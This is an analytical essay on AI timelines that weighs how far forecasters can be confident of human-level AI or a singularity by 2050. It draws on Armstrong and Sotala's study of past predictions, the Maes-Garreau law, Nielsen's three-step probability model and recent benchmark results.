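The best-known critics of short forecasts often disagree with the companies more about method than about 2050. LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, but that view does not imply a date for reaching it another way. In his Senate testimony, Bengio had listed LeCun, Hinton and himself among the researchers who had revised their estimates of when human-level AI would come.

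The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Someone can reject that claim and still expect AGI in 2035. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has put AGI about a decade away. He sounded sceptical beside people who expected it in two years, but his estimate falls around the mid-2030s, well before 2050. Neither statement includes a probability for AGI by mid-century, so they don't show that either critic is confident it will or won't come by then.

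Doubts about the next step, an intelligence explosion, weaken the claim about futurists more. In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others published a paper on the automation of AI research. Its more than twenty authors took that prospect seriously. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports that they cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. According to press reports, they also called an intelligence explosion far from certain.

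Bengio had once been at least 90% sure of human-level AI by 2043, and Clark had given better than even odds that AI would build its own successor by the end of 2028. Yet both put their names to a paper that calls an intelligence explosion far from certain, so their short timelines don't make them nearly certain of a singularity. They would probably not call something "far from certain" if they considered it 95% likely, though the phrase could still mean a 70% chance, and a singularity might also come from slower progress.

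### Commercial incentives

Company leaders benefit when people believe that extremely capable AI is close, because this belief helps them raise money, attract staff and sell their products. The AI Futures Project observes that people building the technology tend to give earlier dates than academics, and that Anthropic and OpenAI give the earliest. We would expect this pattern if the incentive affected their forecasts.

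Patel raised a version of this suspicion with Amodei, asking why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if he believed his own dates. A country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company sure that one was coming should want the largest data centre it could get. Amodei answered that companies have to order computing power a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, to about $10 billion. If it bought $1 trillion of computing a year for 2027, expecting that growth to continue, and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

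He answers by separating two forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that he was confident the technical milestone was achievable soon but less certain when the revenue would follow. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years more, or conceivably five. Someone who is 90% sure of an event within ten years, but only 50% sure of it within three, has good reason not to stake a company on it happening within three. Anthropic's spending is therefore consistent with his long-term confidence, although it would also be consistent with lower confidence.

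There are other reasons not to dismiss such forecasts as marketing. Amodei says he gave something like this a 50% chance in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded. The AI Futures Project says some company researchers it respects were predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI would soon automate AI research. Bengio was a university professor who wanted tighter regulation when he gave his short range, and Kokotajlo's dates were early while he worked at OpenAI and after he left. This evidence is not conclusive, because warnings can also make a product sound powerful, and campaigners have their own reasons to make a danger seem close.

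Selection probably explains the high figures from AI companies and safety organisations better than dishonesty does. Like the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed, people at both have chosen a field that attracts those who expect early dates. Their colleagues then share their expectations, and everyone hears the same arguments repeated. The group can be overconfident even if every member is sincere, so the figures are good evidence of what these people believe, but weaker evidence that serious futurists in general agree.

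## What past predictions of AI show about justified confidence

Amodei and Kokotajlo each put the chance of AI matching human experts by 2050 at 90% or more. One way to judge whether such confidence is justified is to look at how earlier predictions fared. Some are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

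### The collected predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the check of Kurzweil's record, and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers had collected the predictions for the institute by searching the literature. Armstrong and Sotala sorted them into dates and outcomes, conditional scenarios, plans for building AI, and general claims about the field, such as that AI is impossible. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

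Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the median of a survey, and the year with a 50% probability if the predictor gave one. This made the predictions comparable but removed any record of confidence, so the study tests only the dates people gave.

The predicted dates varied widely, and two experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as in 21 of 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. All fifteen were bound to fail, since nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so their failure is weak evidence about predictions for later years.

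Forecasters can keep expecting AI in about twenty years without being mistaken. A radioactive atom that has not yet decayed has the same expected wait as it had a century ago. Similarly, if AI always had a 50% chance of arriving within the next twenty years, forecasters in 1950, 1970 and 1990 could all have been right to say so, and there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that it would not arrive by 2010. But someone who reasoned this way in 2026 would give AI only a 56% chance of arriving by 2050 (1 − 0.5^(24/20)).

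The study's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the study's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then supplied new figures that grouped the predictors by field.

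| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group is small, but the futurists' predictions look more like those of AGI researchers than those of any other group. Even so, a fifth of the futurists' predictions were for more than 75 years ahead, which means after 2050 for any prediction made since 1975.

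Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but thought there were still good reasons to distrust experts' dates. The experts disagree widely, many have already been wrong, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise at tasks of this kind. In the research he and Armstrong relied on, experts judge best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right, which nobody predicting the arrival of human-level AI has ever done.

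The collection is also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser (2016) examined a cleaned version with 65 predictions and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees. People who volunteer predictions in public also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, by roughly a decade in AI Impacts' comparison. This is probably because people with something exciting to say are more likely to speak up.

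Muehlhauser found that writers often exaggerate the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In the poll that Michie published in 1973, 42% of the computer scientists thought adult human-level AI was more than 50 years away. Some founders of AI were far too optimistic, but experts have not always made the mistake of predicting AI within a few years.

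### Armstrong's own estimate

Armstrong presented the study at the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Singularity Institute. In his talk, *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) distinguished "grind" from "insight". Forecasters can estimate how long grind such as making a film will take, because enough people doing enough work will finish it, but they can't say when someone will have the insight to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. He complained that many predictions of AI extend Moore's law, which is grind, until computers match the power of the brain, and then assume that the necessary insight will have arrived too.

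An audience member asked Armstrong whether greater uncertainty meant a later date. He said the uncertainty should extend in both directions, because a crucial insight might come tomorrow. His own 80% estimate, which he had not fully formalised, was "something like 5 to 100 years", or 2017 to 2112.

If he left 10% on each side and spread the 80% evenly, he gave human-level AI about a 38% chance by 2050. If he used a log-normal curve, which puts more of the probability in the earlier years, he gave it about 67%. Both figures are far from 90%, even though he had studied the record closely and took the prospect seriously enough to work on its risks.

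### The Maes-Garreau claim

A popular explanation for early dates is that people predict what would save them from death. Some enthusiasts hope to live until someone builds a superintelligent machine, which will then find a way to copy their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", the MIT researcher Pattie Maes gathered public predictions of when such copying would happen. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that each predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn seventy.

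In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the technology writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a general law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope.

The evidence for this is anecdotal. Maes didn't write up her talk or keep her data, so nobody can check it. Kelly made his own small collection of singularity predictions and found that about half named a date within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. That assumption is generous, since someone born in 1950 who predicted a singularity in 2045 would count as expecting to see it at 95.

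Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI right at the end of their lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. An even spread over the sixty years around that date would put about 17% in that range, so the predictions hardly cluster. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests whether older people expect a shorter wait, as they would if people placed AI at the end of their own lives. The correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, which is practically zero.

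These tests count against the strict version of the law for predictions of human-level AI. They are weaker evidence about singularity predictions, because human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, while a singularity might. AI Impacts thinks the law could still hold for those predictions. Even if it does, wishful thinking would be a reason to discount a forecaster's confidence, not to think the singularity will come late or never.

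### Nielsen's three steps

Michael Nielsen, the physicist who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, later tried to work out how much confidence a reasonable person could have. In an essay from about 2010, Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided the event into three steps:

- **A:** People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- **B:** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far exceed human beings.
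- **C:** This transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

Since C requires B and B requires A,

P(C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given B).

Nielsen asked what ranges of probabilities someone could hold while admitting how little anyone understands about intelligence, rather than defending particular probabilities. He would have found it hard to take seriously anyone who gave step A a 99% chance, because there might be an obstacle nobody has thought of. He would have had the same trouble with a 1% chance, because that would take an insight into human thought that he believed nobody had. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

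| Position | A | B, given A | C, given B | Singularity within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Moderate, low end | 20% | 20% | 30% | About 1% |
| Moderate, high end | 80% | 80% | 80% | About 51% |
| Most enthusiastic | 90% | 90% | 90% | About 73% |

Even a person who is highly confident of every step is only 73% sure that a singularity will happen. To be nearly certain, she would have to give each of three equally likely steps a probability above about 98%. Nielsen also allowed a whole century, so the probability of a singularity by 2050 should be lower.

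Assuming that civilisation avoids a major setback raises the probability of a singularity only a little. Nielsen thought the chance of such a setback within the century was at least a few per cent. If that chance is 5%, and a setback would rule out a singularity, the enthusiast's 73% rises to 0.73/0.95, or about 77%.

### Long chains and several routes

Nielsen's equation is correct, but his limits on each step depend on how he divided the event. With a limit of 90% per step, nobody could be more than 81% sure of an event with two steps, or 53% sure of one with six. When a reader raised this problem in the comments, Nielsen replied that adding a step leaves the true probability unchanged. He is right, but the limit on each step then has to rise. If C given B can be as likely as 90%, and that step is split into two equally likely steps, each must be allowed to reach about 95%.

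Yudkowsky thinks this kind of reasoning can make almost anything look improbable. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump would have to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his estimated chances at the later stages should rise.

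The same applies to Nielsen's steps. If machines already matched people, researchers would know much more about intelligence than they do now and would have the machines to help them, so someone could reasonably give step B more than 90%. But she might also expect researchers to have learned that each improvement is harder than the last. Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to drop the 73% ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is higher.

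Another reply is that a singularity doesn't have to follow Nielsen's path. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described technology that lets people "create (or become)" creatures superior to humans. People who became such creatures would skip step A. Step B may also be unnecessary. One of Nielsen's readers pointed out that human-level software could transform the economy without becoming any smarter, because owners could copy it at once and run it faster. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable.

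Extra routes raise the total probability, but counting them can lead to the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. As with Vinge's four routes, extra routes add little if one missing idea would block them all. Justifying 90% confidence this way requires showing that the routes could fail for different reasons.

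### Forecasts that AI has beaten

Recent progress is a better reason for higher credences than either of these arguments. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They had also given a 9.3% chance to the result AI achieved on MATH, a set of competition math problems, while subject experts had given it 21.4%.

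People who already expected rapid progress were less surprised. Epoch AI examined forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They predicted too low a score on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high a score on a programming test (88%, against an actual 81%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

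These results support an earlier date for human-level AI and a higher chance that it will come by 2050, at least for people who had expected slower progress. Moving a forecast earlier usually raises that chance. But a forecaster who has been badly surprised has also learned that she is worse at forecasting than she thought, so she should widen her range. Suppose that in 2026 she gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. If her forecast follows a log-normal curve with a spread (σ) of 1, the chance by 2050 is 59%. Moving her 50% year to 2035 raises it to 84%, but if she also widens the spread to 1.5, it rises only to 74%.

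Someone who already expected human-level AI by 2030, and whose forecasts for 2025 were about right, has less reason to change her date. She can be somewhat more confident in it because she has feedback that earlier forecasters lacked, though that feedback covers only one year and mostly tests with clear answers.

Nobody has had comparable feedback on Nielsen's other two steps. High scores in mathematics and programming make rapid self-improvement more plausible, but they don't show how fast it would be or how much it would change the world. If the surprised forecaster gives each of those two steps an 80% chance by 2050, moving her date earlier without widening her range raises the probability she gives to a singularity by then from about 38% to about 54%.
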